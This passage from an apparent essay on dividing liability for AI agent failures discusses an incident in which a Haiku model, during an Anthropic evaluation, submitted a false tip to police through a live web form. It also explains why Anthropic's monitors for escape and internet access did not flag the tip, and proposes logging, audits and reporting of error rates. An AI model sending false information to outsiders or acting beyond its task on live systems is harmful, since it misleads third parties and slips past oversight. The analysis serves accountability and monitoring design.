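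The police were unlikely to find the tip because their spam filter caught it. This kept a false lead away from detectives, but it also removed the most likely source of a complaint. A developer that waited for complaints might never have heard about this failure.

Anthropic had a better chance of noticing the false tip, because the model submitted it during Anthropic's own test. The most likely explanation for the silence is that nothing was checking for this kind of fault. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one monitor that looks for models escaping from a closed test environment, and another that blocks a model and alerts a person when the model unexpectedly gets internet access. A model with a task on public web pages is supposed to have internet access, so both monitors could work correctly without flagging a false tip.

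The September search covered many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. Software first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the software flagged. Anthropic concluded that, apart from four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems, there were no cases "of similar or worse severity." The tip may not have been in the searched transcripts, one of the two steps may have missed it, or Claude may have found it but judged it too minor to count. Anthropic's statement was compatible with many milder incidents, so readers could not infer from it that nothing else had gone wrong.

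The October report, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended action. Anthropic considers all four much less severe than the break-ins and says the cases it has found had minimal real-world effects. That seems right for the Philadelphia tip, though the outcome depended on a spam filter that Anthropic did not control.

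Under the proposed division, Anthropic is responsible for this failure both as developer, because it trained a model that would send false information to the police, and as deployer, because it gave that model an open-ended task on live websites. It could have told the model not to submit forms, blocked submissions, or used copies of the pages. A Korean summary of the October report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), records Anthropic's view that some of the failures might not have happened if the instructions had clearly stated the target, the permitted actions and the network's limits. Anthropic adds that users give models ambiguous tasks every day, so clear instructions can't replace training and automatic safeguards. It switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm its security and monitoring measures.

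A person assigned to watch the run would be responsible for the tip only if the specified checks included the forms the model submitted. If that person was told to skim a transcript for hacking, whoever wrote those instructions would be responsible for the failure.

Looking for such failures need not have taken 81 days. Software could list every form that a model submits to an outside website, and a reviewer could read the list once a week. With a fixed deadline for telling the people affected,

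longest delay = time between searches + time allowed for notification

so a weekly search and a three-day deadline would have limited the delay to ten days, as long as the reviewer recognised the problem. Reporting laws usually limit only the notification time. Setting the interval between searches would also limit how long a failure can stay undiscovered.

A list of submitted forms is easy to suggest after a model has submitted the wrong one, but Anthropic could not have listed every possible fault in advance, so the deployer also needs a random audit. An audit of a few hundred runs could easily have missed a single false tip among millions, so for actions that affect outsiders, blocking or logging the action is more useful than sampling.

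This case is simpler than many because Anthropic both developed Haiku and gave it the task. If another business had given Haiku the same task, that business would be responsible for letting it submit forms on live websites, and Anthropic would still be responsible for the model's tendency to send false information. The two companies might disagree about which mattered more.

### If everyone has a duty, will everyone escape blame?

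The main worry about dividing responsibility is that the parties will blame one another. The developer says the customer should have audited the system, the customer says the model should have reported the fault, and both blame the overseer who signed the form. If a single party is responsible, a victim at least knows whom to approach.

The worry is justified if the parties share the same duty or split every loss. Suppose a precaution costs $400 and prevents an expected loss of $900. If three parties split all losses equally, a party that takes the precaution pays $400 and saves itself only $300, so none has a financial reason to take it. If one party has the duty and bears the whole $900 when it neglects that duty, taking the precaution leaves it $500 better off. The hiring system with two overseers has the same problem as the three-way split, and the solution is to give each duty to one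 named party.

The records then help determine who is responsible. If a fault never reached the overseer and the deployer has no log of test alarms, the deployer is responsible for that lapse. If the log shows that test alarms were arriving, the next question is whether the check or the agent missed the fault. A party that can't produce its record should have to prove that it did its duty, much as EU product liability law requires of a manufacturer that withholds evidence.

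Victims should not have to wait while the deployer and developer settle who was at fault. The deployer could compensate people outside the arrangement first, then recover money from the developer if the developer was at fault. This puts the cost of the dispute on the companies that chose to work together. It could be hard on a small deployer facing a large developer, so their contract should require the developer to supply its records.

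A fault can get through even when everyone has done their duty. For example, an audit that limits the fault rate to 1% still leaves some faults. The deployer should normally pay for the resulting harm, because it chose to accept that level of risk and benefits from the work. Paying does not mean the deployer was careless, and nobody needs to blame the overseer to justify the payment.

### Would liability cause a flood of false alarms?

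A developer that is penalized for every missed fault but not for false alarms can protect itself by flagging more tasks. In the earlier example of 1,000 tasks, 50 of them faulty, a developer could avoid every miss by flagging all 1,000. Each flag would then mean only that a task had a 5% chance of being faulty, which the overseer already knew. An agent could do the same by ending every report with "there may be errors I have not found".

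Banks have faced a similar incentive. Governments require them to report suspicious transactions and can fine them for failing to report money laundering. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2007), the economist Előd Takáts used a model to show that excessive fines lead banks to also report transactions that are less suspicious, which makes it harder for investigators to pick out the important ones. Takáts found that evidence on banks' reports was consistent with the model, and suggested lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report. AI developers may not respond exactly as banks do, but they have the same incentive, and their extra flags would do harm by causing alert fatigue.

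The problem arises because the developer pays for only one kind of error. Suppose a missed fault costs $1,000 and checking a flag costs $10. If the check always finds the fault, a flag is worthwhile when the chance of a fault is above 1%. A developer that pays only for misses will flag tasks even when the chance is far lower. If it also pays $10 for each false alarm, it will set its threshold at almost exactly 1%, where staying silent and flagging have the same expected cost for the developer.

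Few companies could agree on a price for every error, so the protocol relies on measured error rates. The developer has to publish its miss rate and false alarm rate together, for the same version and threshold, and is responsible if either turns out worse than stated. Publishing both prevents it from making one rate look better by quietly letting the other get worse. The developer doesn't have to pay for individual misses within the stated rate, so it has less reason to flag everything. A vague warning attached to every report would count as a false alarm whenever the work was sound.

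Cases just below the threshold can go into a list ranked by suspicion instead of interrupting anyone. The overseer spends some of the assigned checking time on the cases at the top of that list. The deployer still picks its audit sample at random, so that faults that raised no suspicion might also be found.

Good average rates can still hide a few disastrous misses. If an agent deletes a customer's data, a low average miss rate does not help that customer. The deployer therefore has to say which faults would do the most harm, and the developer has to report its results for those faults separately.
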